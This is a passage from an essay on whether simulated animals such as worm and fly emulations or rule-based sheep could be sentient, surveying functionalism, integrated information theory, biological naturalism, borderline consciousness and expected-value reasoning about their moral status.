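For simulated animals, Cao's objection mainly raises the level of detail required. A program can represent nitric oxide as a concentration that affects other simulated cells, whereas a chip inside a living brain might have to release the real gas. But the program does need to include those concentrations, which moves it from point neurons towards a biophysical model. Cao also warns that the resources needed to simulate molecules could make some copies physically impossible in the time and space available.

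In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) grants that the neurons could be replaced but challenges step 3. Perhaps there is no definite fact in the middle of the series about whether experience is present, so it neither vanishes suddenly nor fades. Suppose that seeing the game *is* a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing producing it counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original bright red experience, but he definitely has no other, such as a faint pink one.

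Mogensen's reply works only if consciousness can have vague boundaries and experiences depend on activity across the whole brain. He calls both assumptions controversial. The example also relies on the assumption that the pattern has to occur in biological tissue, which a computational functionalist would deny. The reply therefore gives people who already hold a biological view a way to avoid the conclusion, but it doesn't show that Robot lacks experience.

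Ned Block objects to step 5. He says Joe's thinking has gone wrong, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience lead him to false beliefs about it. Chalmers says Joe is healthy because he functions exactly like the original person. Block replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether function is all that matters. Mogensen finds the objection understandable but wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument, because something bizarre is clearly happening to Joe.

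### Too fine or too coarse

Computational functionalists who define mental states in very fine detail risk excluding most animals. If being in pain required the same neuron-by-neuron organisation as a human brain, an octopus couldn't be in pain. Even two worms wouldn't have exactly matching synapses. Cao notes that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes towards "a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mental", because only something built very much like us could have mental states.

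If we describe a brain's organisation very coarsely, trivial systems can share it. Chalmers remarks that we could describe the human brain as just two interacting parts, its left and right hemispheres. Two light switches wired to affect each other could have the same organisation, and nobody thinks they share our experiences.

A theory risks excluding animals only if it treats an exact match with a conscious brain's organisation as necessary. Under Chalmers's principle, a match is only sufficient, so anything organised exactly like a conscious brain is conscious, but things organised differently may be conscious too. The principle therefore doesn't exclude octopuses, but it can't rule out coarse simulations either.

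Cao discusses a useful suggestion by the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale that we should describe minds and brains at the same level of detail. "Pain" is a broad category that could cover both humans and octopuses. If we describe their brains equally broadly, they may also have a lot in common. If we describe both brains in fine detail, we should expect the pains to differ in detail too.

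This makes the moral question easier than the one Chalmers addressed. His principle guarantees *identical* experiences, which may well require a very close copy. To know whether it is bad to hurt a simulated fish, we only need to know whether it has some unpleasant experience, even if no real fish feels quite like that. A coarser match might be enough, though the standard for a match would still have to exclude the light switches.

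### Spreading confidence over several levels

Without an agreed grain, people can divide their confidence among several. Chandaria and colleagues expand Marr's scheme to five levels: behaviour, computation, the physical causes and effects between a system's parts, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Their overall probability that a system is conscious is a weighted average:

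P(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Each weight w is the probability that a given level is the critical one, and each p is the probability that the system has what that level requires.

Suppose someone judges that a neuron-by-neuron copy of a fly scores 0.9 for behaviour, 0.7 for computation and 0.1 on each of the other three levels. With equal weights, the result is 1.9/5, or 38 percent. If the same person puts 80 percent of the weight on computation and 5 percent on each of the other levels, the result rises to 62 percent, with no change in the evidence about the fly.

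Chandaria and colleagues give a real fly a score of 0.913, using equal weights and indicator values they made up as an illustration. The fly does best on the levels that concern its body and surroundings, where it has almost every indicator, but it has only four of the seven computational indicators. By this method, a perfect copy of the fly's brain could still lack much of what made the fly's score high.

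In the strict version of the model, a simulation that has the organisation required at a finer level must also meet the requirements of the coarser levels. So if two people agree on all the evidence, the one who thinks a coarser level is critical must give at least as high a probability of consciousness as the other. That person therefore has reason to worry about a wider range of simulated animals.

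The five levels don't distinguish the cases that matter most here. A program with a map and a ranked list of needs, a network of point neurons and a biophysical emulation all have some organisation at the single computational level. Chandaria and colleagues say that others can add or split levels where theories require it. To compare simulated animals, one would have to split the computational level into several levels of detail and give each its own weight.

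### Which internal organisation a simulation must share

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, examine what it takes for two systems to share an organisation. They use a tiny machine with two internal values, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u and updates itself:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine's output is x. The table shows how the machine runs on inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, and what happens if an experimenter forces y to 0 at time 1.

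| Time | Input | x | y | x after the interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three devices could produce the normal outputs and are indistinguishable from the outside. A recurrent device has two memory cells that it keeps overwriting. An "unfolded" device has a separate part for each value at each time, so signals only move forwards. A lookup table stores the right outputs for all 16 possible sequences of four inputs.

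The three devices respond differently to interference. Jamming one memory cell in the recurrent device holds y at 0 from then on. In the unfolded device, an experimenter would have to jam a different part for every time step to get the same effect. The lookup table has no part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma therefore say that the devices have different internal organisations, and that a theory of consciousness may treat them differently.

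Chandaria and colleagues, by contrast, treat a recurrent network and its unfolded copy as running the same algorithm when they discuss recurrent processing theory. On their view, a computational functionalist should say that both are conscious or neither is. Researchers who share much of the same framework can disagree about what counts as the same computation, even for a machine with two binary values.

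Kanai and Ma require the matching states to be real distinctions within the system that affect what it does next, not labels added by an observer. A replayed animation of the sheep model fails this test because changing a sheep's position in one frame doesn't affect the following frames. Their approach also suggests an answer to Tomasik's puzzle about deleting code that never runs. Only parts active in producing the present state count, so removing idle code wouldn't remove an experience.

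Kanai and Ma's main theorem says that if consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation, any system that shares a conscious animal's organisation shares its consciousness, even if people call the system a simulation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem is useful because sceptics must then name what a simulation lacks. Exact matches are unrealistic because brains are noisy, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. If a simulation's organisation differs from the animal's by less than ε, and experience changes by at most L times as much as organisation does, then the two experiences differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows L for any animal, or whether a single value exists.

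One of their conditions for an acceptable coarse description is that its current state, together with any input or interference, must determine its next state. Suppose the activity of two of a worm's neurons reflects recent harm, and a coarse program stores only their total activity. The first neuron's activity halves every minute, while the second's falls by 10 percent. A total of 10 becomes 5 after a minute if all the activity is in the first neuron, but 9 if it is all in the second. The current total doesn't determine the next one, so a description that uses only the total fails the condition.

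If both neurons lost 10 percent a minute, a total of 10 would always become 9 a minute later. The coarse description, which records only the total, would then be enough to predict the next total, as long as experimenters interfered only in ways that add to it, such as giving another shock. A program that stored one number could then share this part of the worm's organisation without having any neurons. But if experimenters could also silence a single neuron, the total would again not be enough, because the effect would depend on how much of the total that neuron held.

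Kanai and Ma admit that their conditions don't select a single level of detail. Integrated information theory has a rule that does, but Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that a system supports experience at several levels at once.

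## Views on which no digital simulation of an animal would feel

Computational functionalists think a simulated worm could feel if it matched a real one closely enough, though they disagree about how close the match must be. Other philosophers and neuroscientists think a program on an ordinary computer would feel nothing even if it simulated every ion channel in the worm.

### The argument from simulated storms

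In 1980 John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the same point about simulated planes, which don't fly. Applied to a worm, the argument runs:

1. Simulating a physical process doesn't produce its effects. A simulated storm wets nothing.
2. If a worm feels anything, its feelings are effects of physical processes in its nervous system.
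3. So a simulated worm feels nothing.

The first premise is true of storms but not of everything. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does multiply 7 by 8. A process counts as a calculation because of how its steps are organised, so copying that organisation produces another calculation. A storm wets people because it contains water, which a simulation doesn't supply by copying the storm's organisation. The storm example doesn't show that feeling is more like wetness than like multiplication, so the argument needs a separate reason to think so.

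Kanai and Ma also ask where a simulation's effects are supposed to appear. In a detailed virtual world, simulated water could dissolve simulated salt and cool a virtual body, though the computer would stay dry. A critic can answer that nothing has really dissolved and only some numbers have changed. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of a simulated worm's pain.

Searle had a separate reason for his view. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he could give answers that convinced Chinese speakers outside that he knew the language, without understanding any of it. He concluded that following formal rules, which is all a computer does, isn't enough for understanding.

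A person could run a model worm with pencil and paper, because the rules for its neurons' voltages are only arithmetic. With 302 neurons, steps of one millisecond and one minute per neuron update, one second of the worm's life would take 302,000 minutes, or about seven months without a break. It is hard to believe that these calculations would produce pain. But this intuition may be weak evidence, because it is also hard to see why ions crossing a membrane should produce pain, and in animals they apparently do.

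Kanai and Ma reply that a room only shuffling symbols probably lacks the physical organisation of a mind. If the whole room did have that organisation, Searle would have to say what was still missing. His answer was the brain's "causal powers". He allowed that an artificial machine might have them, but he never specified what they were.

Harnad argues that sensing, unlike calculating, can't be done just by running a program, because a simulated eye detects no light. On this view, a robot is a better candidate for sentience than a virtual animal. The walking robot that a model fly brain steers using a webcam would be able to detect light, which the fly in Minecraft can't do.

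### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a precise account of what a program lacks. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as existing for its subject and being a single whole. Its proponents then look for physical systems with matching features, defined by how the systems' parts affect one another.

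Two tiny circuits illustrate the idea of a whole. In one, units A and B each copy the other's last state. If A is on and B is off, B will be on and A off at the next step. Cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state unpredictable, and cutting the other connection does the same to A, so every way of dividing the circuit loses information. In the other circuit, B copies A but does not affect it, so a cut in the direction from B to A loses no information.

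The theory's measure of integration, φ, is roughly how much is lost when the system is cut where the cut does the least damage. It is above zero for the first circuit and zero for the second. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), φ is zero for every purely feedforward system, so flybody's walking controller would have a φ of zero even if someone built it as a physical circuit. The theory attributes experience only to a "complex", a set of parts with a higher φ than any set that overlaps it.

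The case against sentience in simulated animals needs two premises. The first is that physical parts share an experience only if they form a complex. The second is that the parts of a conventional computer don't form a complex, whatever program it runs. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, support the second premise with a small example, in which they designed a simple computer to simulate a system of four logic units exactly.

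| | The four-unit system | The computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates needed for each step | 1 | 8 |
| Integration of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Complexes | One, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Effect of choosing a different system to simulate | The causal structure changes greatly | The causal structure stays much the same |

The computer keeps the four simulated states in a register and computes the next ones from stored instructions, while a clock controls when the register updates. Signals must pass through a few bottlenecks, which is partly why the machine breaks up into separate complexes. Marshall and colleagues report that treating groups of its parts as larger units doesn't restore the original structure.

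*Only what exists can cause* (2022) adds that the small complexes, in places such as the clock and the memory registers, would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. If they had some slight experience, it would have nothing to do with the simulated animal. By this reasoning, any experiences in a laptop would be the same whether it was running *Wolf Sheep Predation Simple* or a perfect emulation of a mouse.

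Nobody has calculated φ for a real laptop. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that the number of states and partitions to check grows exponentially with the system's size. *Consciousness* (2014) offers only a suspicion that a computer simulating the biophysics of a human brain would break up into many small complexes. The 117-unit machine makes this suspicion more plausible for computers with the same basic design.

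The theory also has some support from human brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people don't seem to need it to be conscious. The theory predicts this because the cerebellum's circuits are mostly feedforward and divided into modules. The theory led to a clinical test that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the response. The test reliably distinguishes conscious patients from unconscious ones, but it doesn't measure φ directly, and other theories of consciousness may also explain its results.

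The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that the theory implies a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Albantakis replies that every complete theory will have to imply that some very simple system has experiences, and that adding a requirement just to avoid this would be unscientific.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection that they call the unfolding argument. It targets any theory that makes consciousness depend on a particular causal structure:

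1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
2. For any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a feedforward network that gives the same responses for as long as the test lasts.
3. According to integrated information theory, the network with feedback can be conscious and the feedforward one can't.
4. No such test could show that the theory is right about the two networks, so the theory is either false or untestable.

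*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) compares two circuits that operate a tollbooth with the same outward behavior. Both store three bits and pass through corresponding states, but one uses feedback and scores above zero for integrated information, while the other is strictly feedforward and scores zero.

Unfolding a human brain would take an impractically large number of parts, because each neuron has to be copied at every time step. Unfolding a worm's 302 neurons would be more manageable, taking about 18 million parts for a minute of behaviour in one-millisecond steps.

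Albantakis answers that the argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, which makes their reports better evidence than the same words from an unfolded replacement. This is a reasonable defence of experiments on people, but it helps less with flies, which make no reports. Applying the theory to a fly or to its feedforward copy requires extrapolating from humans.

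Kanai and Ma reply that interfering with the parts would reveal the difference, as it did with their two-value machine. Such interference would show that the two networks differ, but not that the difference affects experience. Even if the unfolding argument succeeds, it only removes a reason, based on one theory, to deny that simulated animals feel, and gives no positive reason to think they do.

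### Running the model on different hardware

Integrated information theory doesn't require living cells for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure much like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Marshall and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to conventional computers. They want to analyse neuromorphic computers, whose design is closer to a brain's, and expect to find either very little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system, or a rich structure that matches it.

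Loihi 2, the neuromorphic chip that runs the worm network, is digital, and each of its cores updates many model neurons in turn. The chip's physical connections therefore don't have to follow the worm's wiring, so calling it neuromorphic doesn't settle whether the network could feel on these views. A chip with a separate circuit for every neuron and a wire for every synapse would be a much better candidate.

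Kanai and Ma think the theory's case against experience in ordinary computers is weaker than it looks. Proponents usually start from the computer's physical components, but the system's own dynamics might determine different units, such as combinations of components. The theory also permits experience at only one level of description, the one with the highest φ. Without that rule, a simulated worm might have experiences at the level of its model neurons, whatever was true of the transistors running the simulation.

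### Seth's argument from life

Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The neuroscientist says he is giving reasons for doubt and not proving that a conscious machine is impossible. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The basic job of a brain is to keep a body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry.
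2. Emotions and moods are the brain's way of perceiving how that regulation is going, and other conscious experiences build on them.
3. The regulation has no bottom level at which living matter gives way to a program. Each neuron is itself a cell that has to keep rebuilding itself.
4. Computers do have such a level, since the same program can run on different machines and does nothing to maintain any of them.
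5. So consciousness probably depends on being alive, and running a program isn't enough.

Seth also argues that brains may do things that no digital program does exactly. Timing matters in a brain, whereas a standard computation depends only on the order of its steps. Electric fields and diffusing chemicals vary continuously, and a program can only approximate them. This argument is weaker than the one from life, because an approximation with errors smaller than the noise in a fly's brain might lose nothing that matters to the fly.

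Simulating metabolism would not satisfy Seth, because he counts metabolism, like digestion, among the functions that necessarily involve particular materials. Suppose each neuron in a model worm has an energy store that firing uses up and simulated food refills, and the neuron dies when the store is empty. This would make the worm's behaviour more realistic, but the neuron would take in no real food and rebuild no membrane. When it ran out of energy, the memory that represents it would be undamaged and the chip would still have power.

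A robot that had to find its own electricity would be a little more like a living thing, because it could actually run out of power, but it still wouldn't make its own parts as a cell does. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more lifelike. He doesn't insist on carbon chemistry, so an artificial organism that built and repaired itself from other materials could be conscious on his view.

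Seth offers a reason to treat feeling as more than organisation, which the storm argument lacked. He argues that feelings are about staying alive, and that a program is not alive. Kanai and Ma respond that he still has to identify what living matter contributes. If metabolism matters because it creates needs that the brain must track and rank, a program can have variables that play the same role, but if the chemistry itself matters, someone has to explain why.

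Every animal known or suspected to be conscious is alive, but all of them also evolved and have bodies made of cells, so the pattern can't show which of these features is essential. Seth's case is stronger for feelings such as hunger and pain, which plainly concern the state of the body, than for experiences such as seeing blue. Hunger and pain are also the experiences most relevant to whether a simulated animal could suffer.

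### Godfrey-Smith's argument from brain rhythms

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also thinks biology matters, but he points to something more specific than life. In his talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith 2023), he says that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity: signals that neurons send to particular other neurons through synapses, and large-scale electrical patterns, such as the brain waves that an EEG records. These patterns come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire.

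Much of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded activity in its brain. Rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles per second seemed to track whether the fly was attending to the shape. Reward affected these rhythms, and they became much weaker in a sleep-like state.

In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, which flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and at first their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that they associated the small object with reward. Afterwards the flies were more likely to attend to the small object, and their brain activity synchronised with its flicker.

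At any moment a person has one overall experience that includes what they are attending to, what is in the background, how their body feels and what mood they are in. Godfrey-Smith argues that a pattern of activity spread across the brain, which every sense and mood can disturb, would explain this well. He concludes that to have experiences, an artificial system would need "something physically like" these features of nervous systems.

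Shiu's model of the fly brain doesn't represent electric fields. A biophysical model could calculate the field around each neuron and let it influence when nearby neurons fire. The results might then show a rhythm of 25 cycles per second, but no such rhythm would spread through the computer's chips, which would be doing billions of steps of arithmetic per second. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, the biophysical model would be no closer to feeling than Shiu's.

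The experiments show that certain rhythms accompany attention in flies, but not that the rhythms produce experience or even have much effect of their own, since a rhythm could be a by-product of many neurons firing together. Ned Block put another problem to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which might disturb such rhythms. If the rhythms matter so much to consciousness, the effects on experience should be obvious. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

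A computational functionalist can also accept everything the experiments found. If rhythms matter because they coordinate distant parts of the brain, a program that coordinated its parts in the same way would have what matters. Godfrey-Smith replies that two systems never do exactly the same thing, because their timing and other details always differ. He rejects the argument from gradual neuron replacement for this reason. This shows that a small physical change could alter experience slightly, but not that all the small changes together would remove it.

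His view makes feeling more plausible in real animals than in programs. Flies have the relevant patterns, and so does *Hydra*, a tiny relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons. He says he doesn't know whether nematodes have them. If the nematode *C. elegans* lacks them, his theory gives no reason to expect feeling in the worm or in any copy of it.

### What would matter instead of detail

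On these views, making a simulated fly more likely to feel would mostly require changing something other than the program.

| Change to a simulated fly | Integrated information theory | Seth | Godfrey-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ion channels and neuropeptides to the software | No help | No help | No help |
| Build its network as physical circuits | Could be enough | Helps somewhat | Helps if the circuits also have brain-like rhythms |
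| Connect the same computer to a robot body | No help | Helps somewhat if the robot must maintain itself | Gives it something like a point of view, but the computer is still the wrong kind |
| Replace the computer with living neurons | Helps if they form an integrated whole | Helps most | Helps a great deal |

As for the last row, Godfrey-Smith expects that lab-grown clusters of brain cells, and machines that combine living neurons with electronics, may raise practical problems quite soon.

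The detail of a program still matters to people who are unsure about these views. Suppose someone was 30 percent confident that software could feel, and lowers this to 10 percent because of Seth's argument. The chance that any particular simulated animal feels falls to a third of what it was, whether it is a connectome-based fly or a rule-based sheep, so the fly remains the better candidate by the same ratio.

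According to integrated information theory, whether a simulated animal feels can depend on the machine running it. A crude network of a few hundred physical circuits could have experiences while a perfect emulation of a mouse on a supercomputer had none that belonged to the mouse. Moving a worm model from a laptop to a chip wired like the worm's nervous system might create a creature that feels, but the worm would behave the same way, and inspecting only the software would not reveal the change.

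## Whether moral status rises by degrees or at a threshold

Suppose a team starts with a rule-based fly and adds a body, a connectome, ion channels and neuropeptides, one at a time. If the finished model can feel and the first version couldn't, the capacity to feel may have appeared at a single step or grown over many. Which of these happened affects how we should treat the versions in between, which include most of the detailed models people have built so far.

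### Four things that could increase with detail

Someone who says that a more detailed fly "matters more" could mean any of four things.

| What increases | What it measures | How it could change by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sentience | How confident we should be that the model feels anything | A reader accepts Seth's argument from life and becomes less confident about every simulated fly |
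| Degree of sentience | How far the model is a feeling being, if that comes in degrees | A model that barely counts as feeling becomes a clearer case |
| Intensity | How strong its pains and pleasures are | A fly that definitely feels gets a stronger shock |
| Moral weight | How much a harm to it counts | Two people agree on all the facts about a fly, but one gives its pain less importance |

Probability describes our evidence, degree and intensity describe the fly, and moral weight is an ethical judgement.

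Degrees of consciousness are easy to confuse with the intensity of an experience. Someone with a mild itch is as clearly conscious as someone with a broken leg. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, a simulated fly might have an agonising pain that was only slightly conscious. Some philosophers reject degrees of consciousness partly because it is hard to say what that would mean.

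More detail doesn't have to raise all four. If a modeller added the circuits that let a hungry animal turn down its danger signals, the model would become more lifelike and perhaps more likely to be sentient, but any pain it felt when hungry might be weaker.

### The view that experience is either present or absent

*The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, states the threshold view that a mental state is either conscious or not. A patient going under anaesthetic may be barely awake, but being barely awake definitely feels like something. The patient's wakefulness comes in degrees, but whether the patient has any experience does not.

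In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen questioned the "levels" of consciousness that doctors use to rank patients with brain injuries. They doubted that having a subjective point of view comes in degrees. They also thought that a single scale hides several differences, such as what a patient can experience and what the patient can do with that information. By the same reasoning, a simulated fish with good vision and no memory would be neither more nor less conscious overall than one with a good memory and poor vision.

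The threshold view leaves open where the threshold is and whether we could ever find it. It also allows some beings above the threshold to matter more than others. A fly could be clearly above it, for example, but have experiences so few and faint that much less could go wrong for it than for a dog.

The threshold view faces a difficulty because modellers can add detail in tiny steps. They could add a fly's 140,000 neurons one at a time, and refine each neuron in even smaller steps. If the first version feels nothing and the last feels something, the threshold view implies that one of these tiny steps made the difference.

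### Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is probably no sharp threshold for consciousness. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates the two groups, or some cases are borderline. In a borderline case, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the system has experiences. He finds the first two very counterintuitive, and adds that they often don't avoid the problem. For example, someone who thinks every electron is conscious still has to say which *collections* of electrons are.

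Schwitzgebel's main argument against a sharp line is that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. For example, in a simulated sheep with a global workspace, the winning message might reach all the other routines, most of them or only one. His *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* suggests that information in an AI system could partly enter such a workspace, leaving the system neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

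Schwitzgebel sees no evidence that many abilities appear together as we move from simpler to more complex animals, or as a fetus develops. This weakens a comparison that a defender of the sharp line might make between consciousness and water, which cools gradually and then freezes. Many properties of water change together when it freezes, so if consciousness worked like that, many abilities should appear together too. If consciousness can instead appear while everything else stays nearly the same, it seems to have almost no effect on what an animal does.

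Modellers could add detail to a simulated fly step by step and check whether memory, attention and learning all suddenly improved at the same point. If they did, that point would be a plausible threshold for moral status, though this wouldn't prove that experience had begun there.

Another defence of a sharp line is that only a very small experience appears there, so little else needs to change. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, even though a penny buys almost nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that it is hard to find an animal with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, and the search for a simple enough system could end with thermostats.

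This reply is weaker for software than for animals. A programmer could build all the machinery that some theory requires and give it a single thing to represent, such as "too hot". But the programmer could also build it in small steps, so the problem of where to draw the line would return.

Many philosophers object that borderline consciousness is inconceivable, since even faint experience is still experience. Schwitzgebel thinks they are asking for something contradictory. To imagine what a borderline state is like, we would have to imagine a state that is definitely like something, and then it wouldn't be borderline. This is a good answer to the objection, but it gives us no positive idea of what a borderline conscious fly would be, and Schwitzgebel accepts that we will have to live with some dissatisfaction.

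He leaves the moral implications to the reader. If a fly model really is a borderline case, we shouldn't say it has a 50 percent chance of being sentient, because that implies there is an answer we don't know. Even if we knew everything about the model, there would still be no answer. Giving its apparent pain some intermediate weight seems natural, but its being a borderline case doesn't determine how much.

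### What "more conscious" could mean

Being a borderline case of a conscious subject is different from being a fraction of one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) point out in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that a system could in principle be exactly 0.3589 of a conscious subject. Another system could be indeterminate between zero subjects and one without being any particular fraction.

Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the best-known objections to the view that consciousness comes in degrees fail. He thinks the truth of this view depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply it.

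Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, defend the phrase "more conscious" by arguing that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective. "Bent" is a familiar example, since a rod with any bend at all is bent, but one rod can be more bent than another. If consciousness is like this, there is a threshold at zero and degrees above it, so the threshold and graded views could both be partly right. The grammar of "conscious" can't establish Tomasik's stronger claim that nothing is quite at zero.

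Veit (2022) suggests that animal sentience may be a bundle of capacities that vary along several dimensions. In that case, adding detail could make a simulated fly more sentient in one respect and leave it unchanged in the others. There might be no fact about whether a fly model with rich vision and weak pain is more or less sentient than one with strong pain and no vision. To rank them morally, we would have to decide how much each dimension matters, and pain would presumably count for more than vision.

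### Bostrom's fractional experiences

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of Experience*, argues that experience can come in fractions. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, then imagines building the computer from unreliable parts. If, for example, its logic gates gave the correct output only 99 percent of the time and a program used them a thousand times, about one run in 23,000 would have no errors. In that run, the computer would pass through the same states as a reliable machine.

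Real computers are slightly unreliable but still run their programs. If a machine's outputs are completely random, it isn't running the program at all, even if it happens to produce the right states. Reliability can vary smoothly between these extremes, and Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience would vanish at one exact level. He concludes that the *quantity* of experience falls gradually, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind.

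A pain that fell from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. Bostrom also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the machine runs the program. He thinks fractions might then help make our concept of a mind more precise.

Bostrom's argument that unreliable hardware could produce a fraction of an experience doesn't directly support the idea that a crude simulated animal has a fraction of an animal's experience. It concerns the hardware's reliability, not the simulation's detail. If a point-neuron model of a fly could feel, a reliable laptop running it would produce one whole stream of experience, however unlike a real fly's. Adding random noise to the model neurons wouldn't change this, because the computer would still carry out its instructions reliably.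 Bostrom avoids arguing from animals of different sophistication because the quality of their experience changes too.

### A billion simple agents and a thousand emulated flies

If we can't tell which simulated animals are sentient, we could multiply the number of each kind by the probability that an animal of that kind is sentient. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Simulation | Number of animals | Probability that each is sentient | Expected number sentient |
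|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agents | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| Fly emulations | 1,000 | 5 percent | 50 |

On these figures, the agents seem to deserve 20 times as much concern as the flies, if a sentient agent would matter as much as a sentient fly. If a sentient agent would matter only a twentieth as much, the two groups would deserve equal concern.

The expected number of sentient agents, a thousand, is an average over possibilities and is misleading as a forecast. The agents all follow the same rules, so presumably either all billion are sentient, with a probability of one in a million, or none are. By contrast, if a billion people each faced a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand of them would almost certainly die.

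Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would avoid this result, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a studio ignores any risk below 0.1 percent and releases 10,000 kinds of simulated animal, each with an independent 0.01 percent chance of being sentient. It would ignore every one of those risks, even though there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one kind is sentient.

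A better reason for caution is that nobody has evidence for a figure as precise as one in a million. If the true figure were one in 20 million, the agents' expected number would fall to 50, the same as the flies'. At one in a billion, it would be 1. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by experiment or theory, so the comparison would depend on a guess.

It is also unclear what to do for the agents. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Birch describes someone who advises never using antibacterial soap on Tuesdays, because it causes bacteria unbearable pain, but using it freely on Wednesdays. He can't prove that bacteria feel nothing, but he calls the advice unreasonable because no evidence favours it over the alternatives.

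If a sheep in *Wolf Sheep Predation Simple* felt something, we wouldn't know whether walking was pleasant for it or whether deletion was a harm or a relief. With a faithful fly emulation, the real fly's behaviour would at least suggest that heat is bad for it and sugar is good. The larger expected number of simple agents like the sheep may be a reason to keep studying the question, but it is a poor reason to spend resources protecting them instead of the emulated flies.

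### A small chance or a small weight

A low probability of sentience and a low moral weight can give the same expected value but still call for different decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory runs a thousand identical fly emulations. On one view, there is a 10 percent chance that they are fully sentient. On another, they are certainly sentient, but each has a tenth of a real fly's moral weight.

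| | 10 percent chance of full sentience | Certain sentience at a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Equivalent to 100 real flies | Equivalent to 100 real flies |
| What could be true | 90 percent chance of 0, 10 percent chance of 1,000 | 100 in every case |
| Value of a perfect test for sentience | 80 | 0 |

Suppose each unprotected fly suffers one unit of harm if it is fully sentient, and protecting all thousand costs the equivalent of 200 units. The expected harm is 100 whether the flies have a 10 percent chance of being fully sentient or certainly feel but count for a tenth. Since this is less than 200, the laboratory leaves them unprotected. Now suppose it can test whether the flies feel. In the first case, there is a 10 percent chance that they do, and the laboratory will then spend 200 to protect them. Otherwise, it spends nothing and no fly suffers. The average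 loss therefore falls from 100 to 20, which is the saving of 80. In the second case, the laboratory learns nothing new from the test, so the loss stays at 100.

The threshold view gives more reason for research before running an emulation in large numbers. It also makes mass copying riskier, because a single mistake about sentience would apply to every copy. Some copies could be sentient and others not only if the hardware also matters, as it does in integrated information theory.

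These totals assume that each identical copy adds another experience. Bostrom defends this assumption with the example of copying a brain in severe pain. If the two identical brains shared a single experience, making the copy would cause no additional pain, which seems wrong. He also notes that in an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. If duplicates added nothing, torturing someone in such a universe would add no suffering.

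### Sandberg's principle for emulated animals

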